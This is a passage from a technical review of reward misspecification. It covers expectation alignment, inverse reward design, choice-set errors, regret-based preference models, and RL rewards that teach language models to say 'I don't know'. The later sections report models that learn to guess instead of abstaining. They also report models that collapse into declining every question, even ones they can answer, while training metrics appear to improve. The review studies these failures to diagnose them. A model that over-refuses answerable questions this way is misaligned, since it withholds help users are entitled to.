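The framework starts from two versions of the same task, each an MDP without a reward. D_H describes the agent and its surroundings as the user imagines them, and D_R describes them as they are. Both have the same states and starting point, but the available actions, their effects and the discount factor may differ.

Mechergui and Sreedharan express the user's expectations about where the agent will go in terms of occupancy frequency. A state's occupancy frequency is the average number of visits a policy makes to it, with later visits discounted like later rewards. Each expectation consists of a set of states, a comparison sign and a limit. For a household robot, "never enter the nursery" means that the frequency for the nursery equals 0, and "get to the charger" means that the frequency for the charger is above 0. They assume only that this notation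 can capture what people want, not that people think in such numbers.

The user then looks for a reward. A reward is "human-sufficient" if every policy that the user thinks the agent might choose under it would meet all the expectations in D_H. It is misspecified if any of its optimal policies in D_R breaks an expectation. The agent should therefore look for an "expectation-aligned" policy, one that meets all the expectations in D_R, whether or not it maximises the reward as written. If none exists, the agent should report that.

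Besides a wrong D_H, problems can arise if the user misjudges how the agent plans, or whether a given policy would meet the expectations, particularly in tasks that involve chance.

Users would have trouble listing all their expectations outright. The list can be very long, whereas a reward takes a few lines of code, and users leave out whatever they think can't happen. For example, a user who believes a robot can't jump won't tell it to keep off the table.

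### Two switches and no shared reward

Suppose an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the agent can do nothing more once it reaches either state. The user wants the safe state and believes that switch 1 leads to it, but switch 2 does.

In this framework, the agent receives a reward for taking an action in a state. No actions remain in the end states, so the only rewards are r₁ for pressing switch 1 and r₂ for pressing switch 2. In the user's model, the agent ends up safe only if it presses switch 1, so the user will accept a reward function only if r₁ is at least as large as r₂. But then pressing switch 1 is also optimal in the real task, where it leads to the unsafe state. The real agent will choose switch 2 every time only if r₂ is larger than r₁, and the user would reject that reward function because the user believes it would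 send the agent to the unsafe state.

No pair of numbers is right in both models, although the agent could reach the safe state at any time. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that sometimes every reward the user would accept is misspecified. They conclude that it makes no sense to look for one true reward behind the one the user wrote. The user's expectations, by contrast, mean the same thing in both models.

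### Working back from the reward to the expectations

The agent sees the reward but not the user's expectations. Mechergui and Sreedharan give an algorithm for recovering these expectations when each one is either "never visit this state" or "visit this state at some point". They assume that the algorithm is given D_H and that the user expects the agent to choose an optimal policy.

Under these assumptions, every optimal policy in the user's model visits every goal state and no forbidden state, since otherwise the user would not have accepted the reward. The algorithm can therefore use the user's model to collect the states that no optimal policy visits, which may be forbidden, and the states that every optimal policy visits, which may be goals. It can't just pick out the states with low and high rewards, because people also use rewards as hints about how to do a task, and they don't bother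 to reward or penalise states that they think the agent is certain to reach or can't reach.

Linear programs find the candidates. Their variables x(s, a) say how often, after discounting, the agent takes action a in state s. These numbers describe a possible policy if, for every state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = δ(s, s₀) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) T(s′, a′, s),

where δ is 1 for the starting state s₀ and 0 otherwise, T is the probability of moving from s′ to s after action a′, and the second sum runs over all s′ and a′. In words, visits to a state equal its initial visit, if it has one, plus discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Maximising the total reward Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) under this constraint gives the best achievable value. The algorithm then tests each state as follows:

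1. To test whether a state may be forbidden, fix the total reward at its best value and add a bonus for visiting the state. If the solution still never visits it, no optimal policy does.
2. To test whether a state may be a goal, fix the total reward at its best value and prohibit visits to the state. If there is no solution, every optimal policy visits it.

Another linear program uses the agent's real model to look for a policy that avoids every forbidden candidate and visits every goal candidate. Each candidate has a slack variable that measures how far the policy falls short, and the program minimises the sum of these variables. If they are all zero, the agent can act without asking the user. If not, it asks the user about the states whose variables are positive. The algorithm makes the confirmed states strict requirements, drops the rest, and tries again until it finds a policy or establishes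 that none exists.

Suppose the user expects a robot to reach its charger through the hall, but the hall is blocked. No optimal route in the user's model goes through the kitchen, so the kitchen may be forbidden, while the hall and the charger may be goals. The robot can actually reach the charger only through the kitchen, so it should ask whether it must avoid the kitchen and whether it must pass through the hall. If the user answers no to both, it goes through the kitchen.

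As printed, however, the program would never generate a question about the hall. For each goal candidate, it requires the visits plus a slack variable to be at least 0, which is always true because neither can be negative. The requirement for confirmed goals has the same flaw, so the program could return a policy that never reaches the charger. A small positive minimum would fix this, and the code behind the experiments may include one. Without it, the claim that the method never violates an expectation does not follow.

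Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world. In each, the user's model was slightly wrong, for example about a movable walkway, the position of obstacles or which doors the agent could use. The simulated user expected the agent to reach one goal and avoid some randomly chosen states, and answered the questions truthfully. The table shows averages for the largest grid of each kind.

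| | Questions asked | Seconds taken | Expectations broken by a baseline that asks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway, 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles, 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms, 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle, 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze, 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

An 11 × 11 grid has at most 121 states to ask about, so the number of questions is small. An earlier questioning method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh solved none of the problems within 30 minutes because it first had to compute an exponential number of policies.

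The baseline in the last column is named after inverse reward design, the method described next, but omits that method's inference. It assigns a high reward to every candidate goal and a negative reward to every candidate forbidden state, then plans with those rewards. The column therefore shows how much worse the results are when every candidate is treated as real.

The algorithm was also given the user's full mistaken model, which a real system would have to estimate. Mechergui and Sreedharan sketch an extension for users who expect the agent to behave reasonably well but not perfectly. A state is then a candidate if at least one sufficiently likely policy avoids or visits it. Far more states would qualify, so the agent would probably have to ask many more questions. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which the user leaves a subgoal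 unstated because the user and the agent understand the task differently.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) also treats the written reward as unreliable, but it still assumes there is a true reward behind it. The designer is limited, rather than the agent as in Sorg's optimal reward problem. The designer checks only that the reward works in the environments they have in mind.

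In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has never thought about lava, so her reward doesn't mention it, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through it. But her reward describes only what is good in places without lava. In those places, a reward that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour, so her choice is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

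To make this precise, let φ(ξ) be a list of features of a trajectory ξ, such as the number of steps on grass, and let the reward be a weighted sum w·φ(ξ). The designer's true weights are w\*. She writes the proxy weights w̃ with an environment M̃ in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write a proxy the better the resulting behaviour in M̃ is by her true weights:

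P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃),

where φ̃ contains the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃, and a larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward:

P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) exp(β w\*·φ̃) / Z(w\*),

where Z(w\*) sums the same exponential over all the proxies she might have written. Since M̃ contains no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero for every proxy. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the exponential or on Z, and the inference leaves the agent as uncertain about lava as it was before.

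Calculating Z exactly is usually impossible, because each term requires solving a planning problem for a different proxy. One approximation uses a sample of proxies. Another computes the robot's behaviour under the proxy in M̃ and treats it as if a person had demonstrated it β times.

The robot also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Suppose the direct route has a penalty of 3 and crosses one lava square, the detour avoids lava but has a penalty of 7, and the sampled weights for lava are −10, 0 and 10. The average lava weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward. That is −13 for the direct route and −7 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. The same rule also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of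 gold.

Comparing trajectories by their worst-case reward also requires a reference point. Adding a constant to a feature shifts the value of every trajectory equally under any one set of weights, so the best trajectory for those weights stays the same. The shift can differ between sets of weights, however, which can change which trajectory has the best worst case. In preliminary tests, measuring rewards relative to the average features of the behaviour in the training environment worked best. Taking the worst case separately at each step was also more robust than taking it once for the whole trajectory, because different sampled rewards can then penalise different kinds of terrain.

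The main experiments used training grids with no lava and test grids with 5 per cent lava, and measured how often the robot entered the lava. In one condition, the robot could recognise lava but the proxy had no meaningful weight for it. In another, two sensors always agreed during training, but in testing one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The robot could not tell which sensor the designer cared about, so it went to a target on which both agreed. In both conditions, the robot entered lava much less often with inverse reward design than when it optimised the proxy literally.

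In the harder conditions, the robot received only 50 raw numbers per square and had no lava indicator. The method still helped. However, every approach did worse when the designer first used a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. No human designers took part, and all the rewards were weighted sums. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method will not work well unless the candidate rewards include one close to the true reward.

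### Whether the two switches rule this method out

Mechergui and Sreedharan claim that their theorem rules out inverse reward design because no single reward works in both the user's model and the real task. Their proof works only if the agent receives no reward for being in an end state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't impose this condition. They attach rewards to states or to features of whole trajectories, so they can give a reward of 1 for ending up safe. Under this reward, the agent presses switch 1 in the user's model and switch 2 in the real task, and ends up safe in both.

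The same approach works whenever there is one goal state and any number of forbidden states, as long as each model has some policy that meets the expectations. The designer gives the goal a reward of 1 and every forbidden state a large penalty. If the penalty is large enough, any policy that risks entering a forbidden state has a negative value, while a policy that meets the expectations has a positive one. The two models may need different penalties, in which case the designer can use the larger. In the earlier example by Littman and colleagues, no penalty was large enough because both routes had some chance of entering a bad state. The benchmarks for expectation alignment put rewards on states and have this kind of expectation, so a single reward that was right in both models existed whenever the agent could meet the expectations.

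A different example does prove the theorem for rewards on states. Suppose the user wants the agent to visit two goals, and the agent spends the rest of its time in a neutral state. In the user's model, the agent can visit each goal once, visit the first goal three times, or visit neither. In the real task, it can visit each once, visit the second three times, or visit neither. Let u and v be the rewards for a visit to the first and second goal. In the user's model, visiting both is best only if u + v ≥ 3u and u + v ≥ 0. In the real task, it is the only best choice if u + v > 3v and u + v > 0. Adding the first condition from each pair gives 2(u + v) > 3(u + v), so u + v < 0, which contradicts u + v > 0. A reward for having visited both goals would still work, but the agent would need to remember where it had been.

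Inverse reward design can fail to infer the right reward even when it can express it. Suppose the user of the two switches writes "1 for pressing switch 1". In the user's model, pressing switch 1 always goes together with ending up safe, so the method cannot determine which the user cares about. In the real task, only switch 2 leads to safety. Each switch therefore earns 1 under one of the two possible rewards and 0 under the other, so the worst case is 0 for both. The method detects the ambiguity, but cautious planning can't resolve it. The agent has to ask the user, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect to be the best use of their method.

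### Options the person never considered

The term Z in inverse reward design requires a list of all the proxies the designer could have written, and other methods of learning from people need a similar list. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when the list is wrong.

In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging, having overlooked a cheaper pack with more peanuts in it. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. The standard model of choice gives option c the probability

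P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β r_θ(c′)),

where θ is the person's reward and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set C. Suppose the robot initially gives equal probability to two kinds of shopper, one who values the cheap pack at 1 and the flashy pack at 0, and one who values them the other way round. With β = 2 and both packs in the choice set, the purchase raises the probability of the second kind to 88 per cent. If the set contains only the flashy pack, both kinds of shopper are certain to buy it, so the probability stays at 50 per cent.

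The same error can arise from wrong beliefs about an agent's abilities. Someone who thinks a robot can't climb stairs will show it a longer route without them. If the robot assumes that the person considered the stairs as an option, it will infer that the person wants it to avoid them.

Freedman and colleagues simulated this problem in four grid worlds, with a simulated person who always demonstrated the best route in their own choice set. They measured how much worse the robot did than it would have if it had known that set. The table shows the average loss for each kind of error, with 24 pairs of choice sets for each.

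| Choice set that the robot assumes | Person's set contains the best option | Person's set lacks the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the person's | 0.04 | impossible |
| Larger than the person's | −0.04 | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | −0.001 | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes about the choice set did not change what the robot did. The 0.04 and −0.04 are equal in size and opposite in sign because swapping the person's set and the robot's assumed set turns any loss into an equal gain, provided the person would choose the same option from either set. When both arrangements are equally likely, the losses and gains cancel out on average.

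The large average in the bottom right comes from a few very bad cases, the worst of which reached 24.7. In these cases, the person picks the better of two bad routes, but that route is the worst one on the robot's list. The robot therefore infers that the person wants long routes through lava, when the person wants the opposite.

This can't happen when the person has at least two options and the robot's list includes all of them, so Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set. That protects against the disasters but not against the peanut problem, in which the robot's list is already too large. They also simulated a person who considered only routes that end at the goal, because people may take "goal" to mean "end". The robot considered other routes as well, and it did worse by 0.666 because of this small difference.

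A person can also be wrong about what the agent has already done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) interprets feedback as a judgement of what the person believes the agent did. It calls a model of the person's beliefs complete if any two reward functions that would lead to the same feedback also assign the same returns to the agent's actual behaviour. With a complete model, unlimited feedback is enough to determine those returns.

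### Judging behaviour against the best alternative

Many systems learn a reward from comparisons, in which a person sees two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one. The usual model assumes that people tend to prefer the segment with the larger total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people also judge how good the agent's decisions were given what it could have done.

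The paper's example compares two segments of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall and the segment ends just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. Only the scrape is penalized within the segments, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer the first.

Knox and colleagues instead base the prediction on regret. When actions have certain effects, the regret of a segment σ is

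regret(σ) = V\*(start) − [rewards within σ + V\*(end)],

where V\* is the best total reward attainable from a state. The probability that a person prefers σ₁ to σ₂ is then logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁)), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and two segments start four steps from the goal. After two steps, one segment ends two steps from the goal and the other ends six steps away. Both have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. The segment that ends closer has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, and the other has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. The regret model predicts that 98 per cent of people will prefer the segment that ends closer.

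When actions have uncertain effects, the regret of a step is the value of the best action minus the value of the action taken, so it doesn't depend on luck. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10, and the alternative is a safe 0. People who always prefer the larger total reward will rank a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. Preferences based on regret show which choice is better.

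Knox and colleagues prove that a learner with unlimited comparisons based on regret can always recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one. This is because only optimal segments have zero regret, so the comparisons show which actions are optimal. Preferences based on total reward don't guarantee this. If every step in the example earned 2 more, comparisons between segments of equal length would stay the same, but the best policy would be to avoid the goal for ever.

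They also tested the two models on fifty Amazon Mechanical Turk participants, who learned the rules of a delivery game and then made 1,812 comparisons in total. The average prediction error was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the usual model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model therefore typically gave the participants' actual answers a probability of about 57 per cent, a modest improvement on the usual model's 54. Both models produced nearly optimal behaviour with large amounts of data, but the regret model did so more often with between about 18 and 90 comparisons.

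If people judge by regret, a system that assumes they add up rewards will mistake a measure of how good each decision was for the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error. The two models of judgment agree when segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same question meet these conditions, so the distinction matters more for agents that act over many steps.

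Regret also depends on what the person thinks the agent could have done. If a robot can't climb stairs, a detour may be its best route, but someone who believes it can climb them will see the detour as a mistake. Knox and colleagues taught participants the rules and removed those who misunderstood them, so their experiment did not test such mistaken beliefs. They note that the model assumes people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely when people have little expertise.

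### Whether goals are easier to specify than rewards

Mechergui and Sreedharan argued in *Goal Alignment*, a precursor to their work on expectations, that people would find goals much easier to specify than rewards. Asking users for goals might therefore help, but users can still have mistaken beliefs about the agent. In the paper's example, a user asks a robot for tea and suggests using a ladder to fetch the good leaves from a high cupboard, unaware that the robot can't climb. The robot has to work out that the goal includes the good leaves but not the ladder.

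In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested whether goals really are easier than rewards for people without AI expertise. In the main study, 15 participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They specified the behaviour in each video both as a goal, by selecting facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward, by giving points to combinations of facts and actions. Another 15 participants saw a goal or a reward and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce.

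| | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Main study (45 of each) | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that highlight facts becoming false (15 of each) | 73% | 67% |
| Points for facts only, suitcase task (15 of each) | 67% | 67% |
| Predicting behaviour (45 of each) | 93% | 91% |

Goals scored low in the main study mostly because participants included facts that were true only along the way, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which it had put down by the end. When new videos highlighted facts as they became false, the difference between goals and rewards almost disappeared. Participants still found goals easier to write. On a workload scale from 0 to 20, writing a goal scored 9.4 and took 82 seconds on average, while writing a reward scored 12.7 and took 149 seconds.

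The scoring somewhat favoured rewards. A reward counted as correct even if it also allowed other behaviour, whereas a goal with a missing fact counted as wrong. Without those lenient cases, the share of correct rewards in the main study falls from 47 to 38 per cent, still about twice the share of correct goals. The follow-up with highlighted facts had only five participants, too few to establish that the two methods are equally accurate. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and note that the tasks were small and involved no randomness. The participants who wrote specifications had also just watched the agent do what they were asking for, so they had little opportunity to be wrong about whether it could do it.

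## Rewarding an agent for declining what it cannot answer

People often misjudge what an agent can do, but when questions have known answers, a designer can measure the agent's success rate on each one by sampling several attempts during training. The designer can then reward the agent for saying "I don't know" to questions it would get wrong, and can base the size of that reward on the success rate.

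### Why a right-or-wrong reward removes abstention

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else favours guessing over abstaining. Under GRPO, this reward can discourage abstention but never encourage it. When a group contains a correct answer, abstentions score below the group mean, so training discourages them as much as wrong answers. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from that group.

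In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. Before training, the model got 38.7 per cent of the questions right and 55.3 per cent wrong, and declined 6 per cent. Afterwards it got 56.3 per cent right and 43.7 per cent wrong, and it never declined, even when it didn't know the answer.

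### A separate value for wrong answers

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the agent has probability p of answering correctly, the expected reward for an attempt is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Abstaining is therefore better when p is below 0.5, the same threshold as for the lenient user in the earlier example.

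This reward encourages abstention when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions. If the group also contains correct answers, abstention still scores above the mean as long as wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Wei and colleagues' claim that every group with at least one correct answer discourages abstention is therefore too broad, although the share of abstentions in such groups did fall during their training runs.

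They trained models on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions and two sets of multi-step questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. In one version of the tests, the prompt included retrieved documents. Their score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents in the prompt.

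| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | −16.4 |
| Imitating "I don't know" on unknown questions | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 | −8.7 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 25.6 |

The right-or-wrong reward in this comparison was 1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, which makes no difference under GRPO. Compared with it, the three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 7.8 points and the rate of wrong answers by 28.9 points. On difficult CRAG questions, which almost no method could answer, the model trained with three values declined to answer 84.5 per cent of the time, while the one trained with two values was wrong nearly every time. Smaller models gained more. The CRAG score rose from 1.9 to 27.4 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and from 29.1 to 40.0 for a Qwen model with 32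 billion.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstention and concluded that 0 works best. But their score gives no credit for abstention, so it measures success for the very user a reward of 0 suits. For a user who values an abstention at half a right answer, the model trained with a reward of 0 scores 49.2, while the model trained with 0.5 scores about 51.6.

Wei and colleagues tested a reward that depends on the model's ability. Before training, they sampled 256 attempts at each question and labelled it unknown if all of them failed. During training, abstaining on an unknown question earned a reward of 1. This raised the average score from 4.5 to 11.7 with the two-valued reward but lowered it from 25.6 to 23.2 with the three-valued reward. They blame the labels, which describe the model before training and become outdated as it learns.

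### Paying abstention according to the success rate

Re-estimating the success rate from each GRPO group avoids outdated labels. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define p as the share of correct answers among a group's attempts, excluding abstentions, and derive a reward of 1 − 2p for abstaining.

| Success rate p | Value of attempting | Abstaining, fixed reward | Abstaining, reward of 1 − 2p |
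|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

Abstaining is better when 1 − 2p > 2p − 1, which again means p < 0.5. The new reward keeps this threshold but doubles the difference in expected reward between abstaining and answering. At p = 0.3, for example, abstaining used to be better by 0.4 and is now better by 0.8.

This undercuts the paper's argument for the change. Pan and colleagues object that the fixed reward sets the threshold at 0.5 regardless of how difficult the training questions are, and that it treats all questions as equally difficult. But a fixed threshold does separate hard questions from easy ones, because p falls below it for the hard ones. Their reward also has a threshold of 0.5. They calculate how much better abstaining is than attempting, 0 − (2p − 1) = 1 − 2p, and use that amount as the reward for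 abstaining. Comparing the two choices again counts the difference twice, which doesn't change the threshold.

Moving the threshold requires information from outside the group of attempts. Pan and colleagues mention a method by Wu and others in which the user states a risk level t and abstaining earns 2t − 1, so abstaining is better whenever p is below t. Pan and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method doesn't need this input, but without it the method cannot treat cautious and relaxed users differently.

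Simply putting 1 − 2p into the reward has a side effect. On hard questions it raises the group mean, which weakens the encouragement for the few correct answers. In a test, accuracy fell by 0.76 points compared with the fixed reward. TIAR therefore calculates the advantages with the fixed reward first and adds 1 − 2p only to those of the abstentions. If a group of G attempts has k correct and w wrong answers, and its rewards have standard deviation s, an abstention's advantage becomes

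(w − k)/(Gs) + (w − k)/(w + k).

The first term comes from the fixed reward, and TIAR adds the second. The two terms always have the same sign, so TIAR can change how strongly a group encourages abstention but not whether it does.

The measured gains are small. Pan and colleagues trained two models on 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, 31 test sets with questions a model should decline, such as those with false premises. They compared F1 scores, which combine the share of these questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. With Llama, TIAR beat the fixed reward on 17 of the 31 sets. They claim the best scores in five of six categories, but they count a category if TIAR led or tied with either model. It did so in two categories with Llama and three with Qwen. Each result comes from a single training run. Adding 0.3 times the adjustment did worse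 than adding all of it or none, which suggests that chance differences between runs may be as large as the effect.

### Asking whether any attempt succeeds

KARL bases rewards on whether the group of responses to a question contains at least one correct answer. If it does, the question counts as solvable, and correct answers get 1 while wrong answers and abstentions get −1. If it doesn't, abstentions get 1 and wrong answers get −1.

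Unlike TIAR, this rule moves the threshold. In a group of eight where the first seven responses are all attempts, each with success probability p, the eighth response gets an average reward of 2p − 1 if it is also an attempt. If it abstains, it gets 1 when all seven fail and −1 otherwise, for an average of 2(1 − p)⁷ − 1. Abstaining is better only when (1 − p)⁷ > p, which means p is below about 0.20. This calculation ignores GRPO's normalisation, which weights groups differently, but it shows that KARL encourages the model to try questions it usually gets wrong.

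The threshold also depends on how many of the other seven responses in the group are attempts. It rises to about 0.32 if only three are, and to 0.5 if only one is. As the model abstains more, abstaining becomes the better choice on more questions.

Gao and colleagues split training into two stages because the early updates that affect abstention come mainly from groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions. Whenever abstaining earns a higher reward than answering wrongly, these groups push the model to abstain before it has learned to answer better.

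1. In the first stage, half the questions use the 1-or-0 reward, which ignores groups without a correct answer. The other half use KARL's reward, which keeps some abstention alive.
2. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward, which turns remaining errors into abstentions where no attempt succeeds.

The mixture in the first stage matters. When Gao and colleagues used only the 1-or-0 reward there, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage never restored the behaviour because there were no abstentions left to reward. Training on questions that the model already answered correctly about 90 per cent of the time also failed. On the test, that model abstained 0.5 per cent of the time and answered wrongly 51 per cent of the time.

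The next table gives the results for Llama on Natural Questions. The last two columns show each model's score, in points per 100 questions, for the lenient user (c = 1) and the strict user (c = 4) described earlier.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Lenient user | Strict user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | −16.6 | −182.5 |
| 1-or-0 reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 12.6 | −118.5 |
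| Three-valued reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 23.4 | −11.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.0 | −24.1 |

KARL is slightly better for the lenient user and clearly worse for the strict one, who would do best with a model that declined every question and so scored 0. With Qwen2.5 7B, the three-valued reward was also better for the lenient user, scoring 6.8 points to KARL's 2.1. Gao and colleagues use a different score, which gives more credit for answering, and rank KARL first on every dataset. Their ranking therefore holds for users who value answers that highly.

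### How a model can stop answering altogether

In one of Gao and colleagues' runs with the three-valued reward and batches of 64 questions, Llama soon declined every question. The rewards within each group were then identical, so training could not undo this.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain how this happens even when the model knows many of the answers. Suppose the model answers a question with probability a = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), where v is an internal score that training adjusts. Standard training includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, whose score was v₀. If a wrong answer costs c, the pressure on v is

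a(1 − a) × [(1 + c)p − c − β(v − v₀)].

The expression (1 + c)p − c is the expected reward for answering, and −β(v − v₀) pulls the model back towards its starting point. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. The pull therefore has almost no effect on a model that has almost stopped answering, although designers include it to stop the model drifting too far.

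If every question had its own v, this would do little harm. Each v would settle where the expression in square brackets is zero, and with a small β the model would answer the questions with a positive expected reward and decline the rest. In a real model, questions share parameters, so losing reward on hard questions also makes the model less likely to answer easy ones. Che and colleagues show that, in the class of models they analyse, collapse also requires the average reward for answering every question to be negative. The average reward then rises towards zero as the model stops answering, so the model appears to improve in the training log.

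Che and colleagues confirmed this with Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 on 500 held-out easy questions. When forced to answer these questions, the model was still right at least 94 per cent of the time. In a control run, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters also almost stopped answering within ten steps, then recovered after about 6,000 more. In all these runs, the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so the result may not apply to refusals in free text.

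GRPO also distorts the reward by dividing by the standard deviation, which can hide the size of the penalty. When answers are rare, a group of eight contains at most one, and that answer's advantage is √7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong. The model is then trained as if the penalty c were 1. With a penalty of 4.5, it should answer only when its probability of being right, p, is above 0.82, but GRPO trains it to answer whenever p is above 0.5.

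### How much to pay for "I don't know"

The condition that answering everything must lose reward also helps explain the results in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention r, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the success rate is above (1 + r)/2.

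| Reward for abstaining | Break-even success rate | Granite 2B: right, declined | Qwen 4B: right, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1%, 0% | 60.6%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4%, 7% | 60.0%, 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0%, 78% | 55.7%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0%, 100% | 48.0%, 41% |

The first row matches the arithmetic, since a blind guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time and so is never worse on average than taking −0.5. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8 per cent right and Qwen 67.5 per cent. Granite's accuracy was below the break-even rate in the last two rows, where it almost or completely stopped answering. Qwen's accuracy was never below the break-even rate, though it was only narrowly above it in the last row, and Qwen always answered more than half the questions. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean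 little.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar condition. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on grade-school mathematics, with a reward of r for a correct answer, b for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. They predicted that the model would keep answering if pr was greater than b, where p is the share of its answers that were right before training (70.1 per cent). Subtracting b from all three rewards sets the reward for "I don't know" to 0 and makes the penalty for a wrong answer b/(r − b) times the gain from a correct one. The critical penalty for this model is therefore 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3 times that gain.

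They also ran six other experiments in which the model could take a reward that didn't depend on being right, four on logic problems and two on finding bugs in code. No run in which pr was greater than b ended in collapse. For the mathematics problems, collapse means answering at most 20 per cent of them. They also found a level of this reward at which every run on the mathematics problems collapsed. At that level, a model that judged each problem separately would still have answered the ones it was nearly sure to solve.

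The boundary between attempting and declining can shift during training because the model's answers also improve. In one logic experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov set pr/b to 0.95, so attempting initially earned slightly less on average than the guaranteed reward for declining. All four runs first moved towards declining and then recovered. In four control runs, the reward for attempting was a lottery with the same initial average, so better attempts earned no more, and all four runs collapsed. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore recommend rewarding attempts generously until the success rate rises, and only then reducing the reward. KARL's first stage has a similar purpose.

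Che and colleagues offer two reasons why the TruthRL models didn't collapse. First, TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, so GRPO's distortion makes no difference. Second, its retrieved documents may make the questions easy enough that answering everything doesn't lose reward. The second reason fits Llama, which already got more CRAG questions right than wrong with documents. It fits Qwen2.5 7B without documents less well, because that model got 30.6 per cent right and 48.1 per cent wrong before training, yet still answered about a third of the questions afterwards.

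One of Wei and colleagues' variants did collapse when they replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule-based checker. The trained model answered no questions correctly and 3.6 per cent incorrectly. The checker probably rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, which lowered the success rate measured during training.

### Rewarding stated confidence instead

Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and also report a confidence q. After training, the system shows the answer only if q exceeds the user's threshold. The reward is

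αy + 1 − (y − q)²,

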